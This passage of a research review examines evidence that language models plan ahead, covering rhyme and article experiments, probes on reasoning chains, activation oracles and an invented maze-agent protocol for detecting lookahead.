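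One alternative explanation is that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" only because the two words often appear together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, including some that promote "an" in general. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would make the article part of the answer. This explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the larger models also chose the verb to match the number.

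Maar and colleagues found that steering a model at the end of a question towards a particular noun changed the article before the answer in all 23 models they tested. They also ran a control on verbs, in which they asked Gemma3 27B, "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and had it continue from "Now there". When they steered it towards the answer 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they supplied "is" without steering, it never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore cannot explain the change, so steering must have changed the number the model was going to give. The effect was unusually strong for this question, however. Across all the test questions, steering changed the number at most 9 per cent of the time.

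These abilities don't carry over well from one task to another. Choosing between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun should be much the same problem as choosing between "a" and "an". But the Qwen-3 models had few features for the upcoming noun, and changing those features made little difference. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases where planning most reduces their errors in training.

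### A model that looks for its rhyme late

The same Qwen-3 models seem to handle couplets quite differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen tested them on 985 first lines covering 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The model usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end of the line, features that respond to an approaching line ending became active. These directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, which brought information about the rhyme sound into the second. The model then wrote a word with that sound and ended the line.

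The researchers tested each part of this account. Near the start of the second line, they turned up the features for an approaching line ending, and all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too early. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". In couplets that the models had previously rhymed correctly, turning the same features down cut the rate of correct rhymes to below 20 per cent.

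They also replaced the rhyme sound by turning down its features at the end of the first line and turning up the features for another couplet's rhyme sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so the stored sound influences the last word. The words in between also changed more than random variation in the output would explain.

But the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen took two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering, and removed the last word of each. They then had the model finish both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases. If the steered line had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing it.

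A minority of couplets did show preparation over a shorter distance, with a feature for "night" active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers found such features while the models were continuing simple stories. In the largest model, only about 10 per cent of the results contained the word, led up to it with a suitable phrase and made sense.

### Information at the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned word was present at the line break, before the model started the next line. Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from the activity at one token, and tested them on 200 more.

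In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the first token of the second line. Gradual accumulation would not produce this pattern, since the later token is closer to the rhyme and comes after more text. In Gemma-3, the advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The rhyme word was about eight tokens away on average, and in ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guesses based on token frequency.

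Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. In one example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright", but replaced the activity at one token with activity from a version of the line ending in "fear". If the model relied on that token for its rhyme, the second line should end in a word like "appear".

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity of a single layer at the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, with the best result at layer 33. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line worked well in earlier layers but stopped working around layer 30, so the information apparently moves from the last word to the line break at about that depth. Five attention heads carry most of this information. When the researchers changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the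 model produced the other rhyme 57 per cent of the time.

None of the other 13 models used the line break in this way. Even when Ma and Rui replaced the activity of every layer at the line break, the other rhyme appeared at most 7 per cent of the time. Replacing every layer at the last word produced it 76 per cent of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B, so these models evidently keep using information from that word.

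The figure of 63 per cent is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of first lines, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78. But the contrast with the other models is too large to be explained by the choice of lines. Steering with many more prompts gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

Hanna and Ameisen describe another case in which a probe can predict a future word from activity that has little effect on what the model writes. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. From the last token of the request, a probe could predict which of four animals Llama-3 8B would write, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a request that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, that animal appeared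 less than 10 per cent of the time, and the original one usually still appeared. The models may have stored the choice elsewhere in the prompt, or they may not have made one yet, since a phrase such as "a small, curious" could precede many animals.

### How far the rhyme studies conflict

| Study | Models | Place of the change | Effect on the last word | Earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
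| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Injected word in 70% of cases | Yes, in several examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Last word of first line | New rhyme in all models | Yes, more than chance in all models |
| Maar and colleagues | The same | Line break | Strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Yes, in those two |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | End of first line | New rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models | Little sign of it |
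| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | Line break | Up to 63% in Gemma-3-27B, almost none elsewhere | Not tested |

Most of the apparent conflict between Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui comes from where in the text the intervention was made. The claim that every model from 1 billion parameters up plans ahead is based on steering at the last word of the first line. At the line break, both papers found a strong effect in Gemma3 27B and little effect in other models, except Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

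The papers also differ in what they count as a plan. Maar and colleagues count a representation of the rhyme sound at the last word if it affects the later words. Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as a model conditioning on the rhyme word. Their description seems safer when only the last word changes, because a record of "fright" is a memory of what the model has read. But their experiment scored only the final rhyme, so it can't show whether Gemma-3-27B wrote the middle of the line to suit that rhyme. The steering results suggest that it did, since lines the model wrote after steering at the line break also led up to the new rhyme.

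The findings of Maar and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Hanna and Ameisen, because both studied Qwen3 models and both tested whether the earlier words in a line set up its ending. The results may differ because one test was more sensitive. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint of the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the model already had the rhyme sound and may have gained little from earlier words that set up the ending. They also changed only the features that met their criteria for a rhyme feature, and they acknowledge that these criteria missed some. A steering vector, by contrast, changes everything that differs on average between lines with the two rhymes.

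Most of these results fit a fairly modest account in which the typical open model stores the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, retrieves it late in the second, and chooses the last few words to suit it. That would be enough to make "trick" predictable from "enduring every", and it is consistent with the late influence of the two attention heads in Gemma2 9B. A few models also move the sound, or even a particular word, to the line break. This could allow them to plan the whole line, but Maar and colleagues leave open whether this is why those models plan better.

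Even those models don't rely only on the line break. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma3 27B from attending to either the line break or the last word, it could still prepare for the rhyme and produce it by using the other. It rhymed badly only when they blocked both. A model with two copies of a plan may behave almost normally after one is changed, so a weak effect from changing one token doesn't prove that the information there is unused.

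### Planning over longer distances

A rhyme is only about eight tokens away, but some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this reasoning a model anticipates. They gave 12 kinds of problem to two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these problems by reinforcement learning. At each token, they used probes to try to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

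One problem is to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. If the digit is 3 and the list is 3, 7, 3, 3, the model has counted two 3s after the third item, and the last 3 is still visible in the question. Looking one step ahead would give the answer, odd. But at this stage the probes gave the correct answer a probability of 51 per cent in both models, about the same as a coin toss. After the model had counted the last item in writing, the probability rose to 97 per cent in the smaller model and 94 per cent in Qwen3-32B.

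A probe reads one layer at one token, so it could miss a plan spread over several tokens. That is unlikely to explain this result, because the models also scored close to chance when they had to answer such questions without writing out their reasoning. If they had the answer in a form the probe missed, they should still have been able to give it.

The smaller model's activity contained some information about the next few tokens. For the next two tokens, the correct one was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time. Accuracy was lower for later tokens, except in problems whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. Successful prediction in those problems is not evidence of planning.

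A probe can predict how long a model's reasoning will be even if the model has not planned its steps. On the counting problem, probes at the start predicted the length well, but a longer list takes longer to count, and the list's length is visible in the question. Xu and colleagues compared this with a problem about whether two points on a map are connected. The length of the reasoning there depends on the route between the points, and the probes predicted it poorly.

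The results were different for questions that depend mainly on knowledge. The probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning, but less accurately than the model could answer without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a planned argument. Even so, when they skipped the reasoning wherever the signal was strong, Qwen3-32B answered 16 per cent of the questions in a common-sense test without it, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

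These results are compatible with the rhyme studies. A model can find a word that rhymes with "grab it" in a single pass, so it can have one ready early. Counting a long list takes more than one pass, so the model can't have the answer ready until it has written most of the steps.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that the distance depends on the task. They compressed a model's activity into a small set of codes, then measured how much the code for an early part of the text reveals about the code at a later decision. The measure is mutual information:

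I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) ]

Here p(a, b) is how often early code a occurs together with later code b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. With two equally common early codes, the mutual information is 1 bit if each is always followed by its own later code, and 0 if the later codes occur in the same proportions after either one.

In sequences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information between a model's early activity and later tokens fell quickly with distance. In a path-finding task, the early activity contained considerable information about later steps of the route. This contrast would make sense if models look ahead when the task requires it, since the first step of a route is right only if the later steps reach the goal. But mutual information is a form of correlation, so a high value doesn't show that the model used the later steps to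 choose the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared models trained to predict one token at a time with models trained to predict several at once, and found no consistent difference.

Ordinary training may give language models little reason to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict the noun, so the mistake does not make the noun harder to predict. In many kinds of reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could give it more reason to plan. The smaller model that Xu and colleagues tested had been trained this way and still did not look ahead when counting, though it may have been too small to benefit.

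The newest commercial models are probably much larger than any of these open ones, and they have had far more reinforcement learning. Signs of planning grew stronger with size in the studies of both rhymes and articles, so one would expect the newest models to plan more. But size does not reliably predict the mechanism, since Llama-3.1-70B did not use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did.

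### Models that reason without writing

Some models can take extra steps before they write a word by feeding a hidden state back in as the next input. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) calls these vectors continuous thoughts. Each one takes another full pass through the network before the model outputs anything, so these steps resemble a game-playing agent's ticks more than ordinary tokens do.

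Such a model could represent one branch at one step and another branch at the next, which would resemble a rat's alternating sweeps. It could also combine several branches in one vector, though the results of superposition studies conflict on how often this happens.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* examines these vectors mainly by using probes to compare them with the steps of a written chain of thought, and by changing them to see whether the output changes predictably. The comparison can show whether the vectors represent the steps of an argument in order. The interventions are also needed because a model might produce vectors that match the written steps but reach its answer by a shortcut. Neither method tests directly for alternatives, because a written chain of thought usually follows one line of reasoning at a time.

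### Two futures at once

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "habit". This suggests that "habit" was available as an alternative before the line began, which makes the two words the closest parallel in this research to the two arms of a maze.

The same team found something similar when they gave the model the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. Asked for one more symptom to check, the model suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active although the text never mentioned it, as were weaker features for diseases of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia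 features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disease. These alternatives concern the patient's present condition, not a future event, but they led to different next words.

In both examples, the alternatives were active at the same point in the text, more like the two competing routes in the Sokoban network than a rat's alternating sweeps. The rhyme experiments did not test whether the alternatives take turns from layer to layer, so they could still alternate to some extent within a single pass.

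In the path-finding models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied, the correct routes that a model didn't use were also present before it answered. The measurement can't show whether those routes affected its choice.

It is less clear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku compares its options. The model may have used "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot, which would make the "rabbit" feature stronger from the start. To compare its options, the model would have to work out something about the line each word requires and prefer the word with the better line. Suppressing "rabbit" removes one option but doesn't change the line it would lead to, so it doesn't test whether the model makes this comparison.

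Researchers could instead make one of the rhymes harder to use by asking for a second line that contains no comparison. This would rule out "like a starving rabbit" but leave "a powerful habit" as easy to write as before. If the model takes the coming line into account when it chooses a rhyme, the "rabbit" feature should weaken at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. If it only picks the rhyme that best fits the carrot, the feature should stay just as strong, and the model would have to work "rabbit" in without a comparison or break the rule.

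## Which methods could find sweep-like lookahead in a network?

No single method is enough, so the most promising approach is to combine probes with an intervention such as activation patching on the same decisions. A probe can show which later states a network represents and, if researchers apply it at every tick or layer, in what order. Only an intervention can show that the network uses those states to choose.

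Researchers who study artificial networks have large advantages over neuroscientists. They can record every unit, repeat a run exactly, and replace the content of one branch while leaving everything else the same. If the network's choice then changes, they know the replacement caused it.

Artificial networks pose their own difficulties. They usually represent more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. If the direction for "left arm" overlaps with the direction for "red wall" by 0.3, a red-wall signal of strength 10 adds 3 to the reading of a left-arm probe. A network that works on many branches at once may have no sweep to find. Networks also lack a theta rhythm to mark where a sequence begins, so researchers have to try many starting points and speeds, which increases the risk of a false positive.

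| Method | What it can detect | Typical false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A later state or word | Habit, or labels the probe has memorised | Content spread over several sites |
| Probe at every tick or layer | Order and alternation | A rhythm unrelated to the options | Branches that are all active at once |
| Sequence scores | Steps that follow one another | Overlap between neighbouring states | Rare or uneven sequences |
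| Sparse features | Content nobody thought to look for | A feature with a misleading label | Content that has no feature |
| Descriptions in words | The same, in readable form | A good guess from the input text | Weak or brief content |
| Activation patching | Use of the content | General disturbance of the network | Content with a second copy elsewhere |
| Steering | Influence on the choice | Activity the network never produces by itself | Content outside the chosen direction |

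### Probes

A probe with many adjustable weights can score well by memorising labels, as Ma and Rui point out. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. In a maze, researchers could give every square a random label, red or blue, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If a large probe gets 95 per cent of the agent's next turns right and 90 per cent of the random labels, it could have memorised both. A linear probe that scores 88 and 55 per cent would be better evidence that the network represents the next turn, despite its lower accuracy.

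Control tasks don't rule out habit. To rule it out, researchers need to know how well they could predict the future from the input or a simple rule. Askari and colleagues, for example, controlled for the nearest-point rule in the route-planning network LEHD.

Probes can also pick up surface details. A probe meant to detect the left arm of a maze might instead detect the colour of its walls. Liu and colleagues describe a solution from brain research, where a decoder is trained on one picture and tested on another that shares only the abstract property of interest. For a maze agent, this would mean training the probe in some mazes and testing it in others with different walls and colours.

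### Probes at every tick or layer

If researchers train a new probe for each tick, accuracy may rise because the same information becomes easier to read. To find out whether the content changes, they should also train a probe at one tick and test it at the others. Kern and colleagues made this comparison for people looking at pictures and found that decoders trained at one moment mostly worked at others, from about 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. If a left-arm probe transfers between ticks in the same way, changes in its output are easier to interpret.

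A signal can fall for reasons other than the network turning to another branch. In the chess network Leela, probe accuracy for later moves rises through the layers and then drops sharply at the last one. Cruz suggests that by then the network relies mainly on its next move.

Combining data from different moments can also hide an effect. Nakano and colleagues found that a place cell could skip theta cycles while the rat ran towards the cell's field, but that including the rest of the session hid this skipping. An agent might likewise alternate between branches only at forks, so researchers should analyse forks separately.

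A recurrent network can alternate for reasons that have nothing to do with branches. Suppose one direction in its hidden state follows the rule

x(t + 1) = −0.9 x(t)

The values start at 1, then go to −0.9, 0.81, −0.73 and so on. If a left-or-right probe happens to overlap with this direction, its output will alternate between left and right wherever the agent is.

### Sequence scores and shuffles

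The path scores from rat research also work on probe outputs, with ticks in place of time bins. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* (2014) criticises such scores because nobody knows how they are distributed when there is no replay, so it is unclear how to calculate a p-value. With networks, researchers can approximate that distribution by training comparison networks on a version of the task that needs no lookahead and scoring those too.

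Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM), the regression method from human replay research, can take a table of probe outputs directly. The last tick before a move should not count as preceding the first tick after it, because the input changes between them. Liu and colleagues suggest that subtracting the backward score from the forward one is sometimes useful, since this removes variation that the two share. This would be a mistake for the Sokoban network DRC, because its routes grow from both ends at once and the two scores could cancel out.

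DRC also keeps the earlier squares of a route active, which would lower any score based on only one square being active at a time. Researchers could instead score only the squares that become active at each tick.

Researchers could find out what TDLM would miss by inserting artificial replays into the network's activity, as Kern and colleagues did with real brain recordings. They could take activity from moments when the agent was actually in the left arm, add a weak version of it to some ticks at the fork, and see how strong it has to be before the test detects it. They should use the network's real activity as the background, because tests on entirely artificial brain data made TDLM look far too sensitive.

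The choice of shuffle matters as much as it does in rats. Shuffling the ticks within a decision is a lenient test because it destroys any rhythm, including a meaningless one. A stricter shuffle replaces each tick with the same-numbered tick from another decision. If the network always alternates left and right, starting with left, the pattern will survive this shuffle, which suggests that it is a fixed routine. Researchers can also swap the labels of the states, as in TDLM, or replace the probe's direction with random directions along which the activity varies just as much.

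Separately trained copies of a network are more like separate animals, whereas a million runs of one copy do not provide a million independent observations. Kern and colleagues used a test that would suit the separate copies. It repeatedly reverses the signs of some participants' scores at random and compares the resulting averages with the real one. With five copies, there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

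### Sparse features and transcoders

A probe finds only what researchers have trained it to find, but sparse features can reveal a branch that nobody thought of, such as "habit" as an alternative to "rabbit". These features are hard to find in the original units. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A transcoder replaces one of the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. This makes it easier to trace how one feature contributes to the next.

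The substitute may not compute its output the way the original does, and people can misread what a feature stands for. Features can also miss things unpredictably, so finding only one branch among them is weak evidence that the network has only one.

Transcoders also require a lot of compute, which Ma and Rui compare to a second training run. In their experiments, attention heads carried the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and replacing the output of feed-forward layers there never produced the other rhyme. A transcoder would not by itself explain why those heads attend to the rhyme word.

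### Tools that describe activations in words

*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced language models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. In the version studied by *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training, and researchers insert the activations into its prompt. They could give it activations from the end of a couplet's first line and ask which word will end the second.

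An oracle's answer might reveal nothing about the model's plans. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the text near the activation and paraphrases it. An oracle that recovers "carrot" and "grab it" can infer "rabbit" from those words, whether or not the model had planned it. The oracle's answers were also often too vague to test, and when the researchers asked for details, it confidently made them up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on text that the studied model wrote and on questions that text inversion cannot answer.

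A simple baseline is to give a language model the original text and the same question, but no activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added no information beyond the text. This baseline is essential for rhymes because a capable model can guess the ending from the first line.

A negative answer isn't reliable either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that, after further training, could not name particular concepts that a linear probe could still recover.

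Natural language autoencoders work differently. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation vector h into a description, and another to turn the description back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

‖ h − ĥ ‖²

The descriptions preserved 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, so a weak signal for a second branch could be in the part they lost.

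The researchers tried this method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot. At the line break before the second line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description. They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time. One successful line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

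Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an edit containing the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. They avoided this problem in another experiment. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit named no number. An equivalent edit for rhymes would change the kind of ending without naming a word, and the researchers would check whether the middle of the line changed to suit the new ending.

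The descriptions often contain false details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give them more weight. This makes sense for finding a stable plan but would work badly for finding a sweep. If a model represented one branch at one token and another at the next, a filter for recurring claims would discard both.

These tools also require a network that can read and write, so they are no use for a small maze agent.

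### Patching and steering

Patching needs controls because any large disturbance can change what a network does. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the rhyme word with zeros, or with activity from an unrelated sentence, the other rhyme almost never appeared. When they used activity from a line ending in the other rhyme, that rhyme appeared up to 96 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90 per cent in Qwen3-32B, for the pair "fright" and "fear".

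Patching one part of a network at a time can miss content that is spread over several parts. Ma and Rui saw no effect when they replaced the output of single attention heads at the line break. Replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word did almost nothing, but replacing the top five produced the other rhyme 46 per cent of the time.

Path patching tests one route through the network. Ma and Rui first ran the model with only the rhyme word's activity replaced, and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the original text again and inserted only those recordings. Any change in the rhyme must have come from information that travelled from the rhyme word through those heads.

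Probes and patching sometimes give different results. In Leela, Cruz could decode the squares of the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Leela may not use this information, or its use may be spread over many squares. Patching can also have an effect when the network doesn't normally use the information at that location, because, as Ma and Rui acknowledge, the inserted content itself might influence the model. To check this, researchers can replace the original content with its average over many inputs and see whether the network's choices get worse.

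Steering needs more data to set up, and it can push a network's activity beyond its normal range. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time over a range of layers, well above the best rate from patching a single layer. Different prompts may explain some of that gap, but the steering vector was also one and a half times as long as the average difference in activity between the two rhymes.

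Askari and colleagues measured how far steering moved LEHD's representations. At the strength they used, the change was a quarter as long as the original vector, and the cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. At twice that strength, the change was half as long and the cosine fell to 0.90. The small change at the weaker setting is reassuring, but even a small change can be unnatural if the activity never normally varies in that direction.

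Changing the input avoids this problem. Askari and colleagues moved the later points of an alternative route closer together, which drew LEHD towards that route. Moving the points farther apart had no meaningful effect, although a network that compares route lengths should then be even less likely to choose the alternative. The first result therefore may not show that LEHD compares routes.

### An invented agent at a fork

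The agent, the mazes and all the numbers in this example are invented. The agent is a recurrent network that receives a map of a small maze, showing the walls, the goal and the agent's position. It updates its hidden state for eight ticks before each move. Every maze has a fork with a left arm and a right arm, and the layout changes each time, so the agent can't memorise the correct turn.

The researchers record the hidden state while the agent is in the left arm, in the right arm and elsewhere. They train one linear probe to recognise the left arm and another to recognise the right. In new mazes, each is correct 93 per cent of the time. They then apply the probes while the agent is at the fork, in neither arm. As in the rat experiments, these probes are not trained on later choices. They would miss lookahead in a network that uses a different code for places the agent has not reached, so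 the researchers train a second set of probes on the agent's later moves.

At one fork, the first set gives these outputs:

| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-arm probe | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Right-arm probe | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Stronger | Left | Right | Left | Right | Left | Right | Right | Left |

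The alternation index from rat research compares events one step apart with events two steps apart. Here, p1 is the share of neighbouring ticks that represent different arms, which is 6 out of 7. For ticks two apart, the share p2 is 2 out of 6. The index is

(p2 − p1) / max(p1, p2) = (2/6 − 6/7) / (6/7) = −0.61

Perfect alternation would give an index of −1. Of the 70 ways to arrange four lefts and four rights, 8 have an index of −0.61 or lower. Shuffled ticks would therefore score this low 11 per cent of the time, so this fork alone is weak evidence of alternation.

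The researchers therefore combine 200 forks, which gives a p1 of 0.80, a p2 of 0.32 and an index of −0.60. They then shuffle the ticks within each fork 1,000 times, and only 5 per cent of the shuffles give an index below −0.06. The observed index is far lower than that, so the alternation is real, at least in the sense that the order of the ticks matters.

If the agent alternated more slowly, spending two ticks on each arm, the index would instead be +0.57. The researchers should therefore also test longer delays and run the same search on the shuffled data.

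### Controls from the dispute about rats

An automatic rhythm could produce everything so far. The experiments on rats suggest four controls:

| Control | If the alternation is automatic | If it depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to turn left, with both arms open | Alternation continues | The right arm fades or disappears |
| Both arms on the right | The two arms stop alternating | The two arms still alternate |
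| Probes that can answer "neither" | Many ticks may change to "neither" | Most ticks still match an arm |
| A goal moved to the other arm | The pattern stays the same | The pattern shifts with the goal |

The instruction is better than closing the right arm, because closing it would also change the paths on the map. The agent needs training with such instructions and with mazes with both arms on one side. Otherwise, a change in its activity might only mean that the situation is unfamiliar.

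The option to answer "neither" matters because a decoder that has to choose an arm can give a confident answer with almost no evidence for either. Suppose the left-arm probe gives 0.06 and the right-arm probe gives 0.02. Scaled to add up to one, these become 75 per cent for left and 25 per cent for right, whereas the separate outputs show that both signals are weak. The researchers should also include activity from other mazes in the "neither" examples, so that the probes learn to reject places outside this one.

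When the researchers move the goal, they should change nothing else on the map. They should also include mazes where the goal is to the left but a wall makes the right arm the only way to reach it. If the network's activity favours the left arm there, that activity may reflect the direction of the goal instead of a route.

### Changing one branch

In the last step, the researchers change what the network represents about the left arm. They choose a maze where both arms lead to the goal and the left one is shorter. The agent goes left 80 per cent of the time. In a second maze, identical except for a wall near the far end of the left arm, it goes left only 10 per cent of the time.

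They run the agent in the first maze. At the ticks that represent the left arm, they replace only the left-arm content with content from the second maze:

h′ = h + P ( h_donor − h )

Here h is the original hidden state, and h_donor is the hidden state from a tick in the second maze that also represents the left arm. P keeps only the part of the difference between the two states that lies along the directions that the probes use for the squares and walls of the left arm.

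Suppose the probability of going left falls from 80 to 30 per cent. In log odds, that is a fall of 2.23, from 1.39 to −0.85. The log odds differ by 3.58 between the two mazes, so the patch accounts for 62 per cent of the real wall's effect. A random change of the same size should have much less effect.

The timing of the patch can show whether the alternation matters. If the agent evaluates each arm when that arm is active, the patch should work at the left-arm ticks and have little effect at the right-arm ticks. If it works equally well at any tick, the network probably keeps information about both arms all the time, and the alternation may be incidental.

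The researchers should also insert content from a maze where the left arm is even shorter, which should make the agent more likely to go left. If it goes left more often after both patches, then left-arm content attracts it regardless of what lies at the end of the arm.

The map stays visible throughout, so the network may restore the original content at the next tick. If the patch has no effect, the researchers should repeat it at every later tick before concluding that the network doesn't use the content. They should also run this test when the alternation index is close to zero, since the network may represent both arms at once.

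The same protocol could work for a language model writing a couplet, with "rabbit" and "habit" as the two arms and the layers at the line break as the ticks. Researchers would train a probe for each word on ordinary text that contains it, with "neither" as a possible output. Instructing the model to end with "habit" would serve as the forced turn. Two rhymes with similar meanings would serve as the two arms on one side, because the probes could not distinguish them by subject. Asking for a second line without a comparison would be equivalent to moving the goal, since it makes "rabbit" harder to use. Finally, researchers would replace the model's representation of one word at the line break and measure changes in both the middle and the ending of the line. They would need to repeat this test at the last word of the first line, where some models store a second copy of the rhyme.
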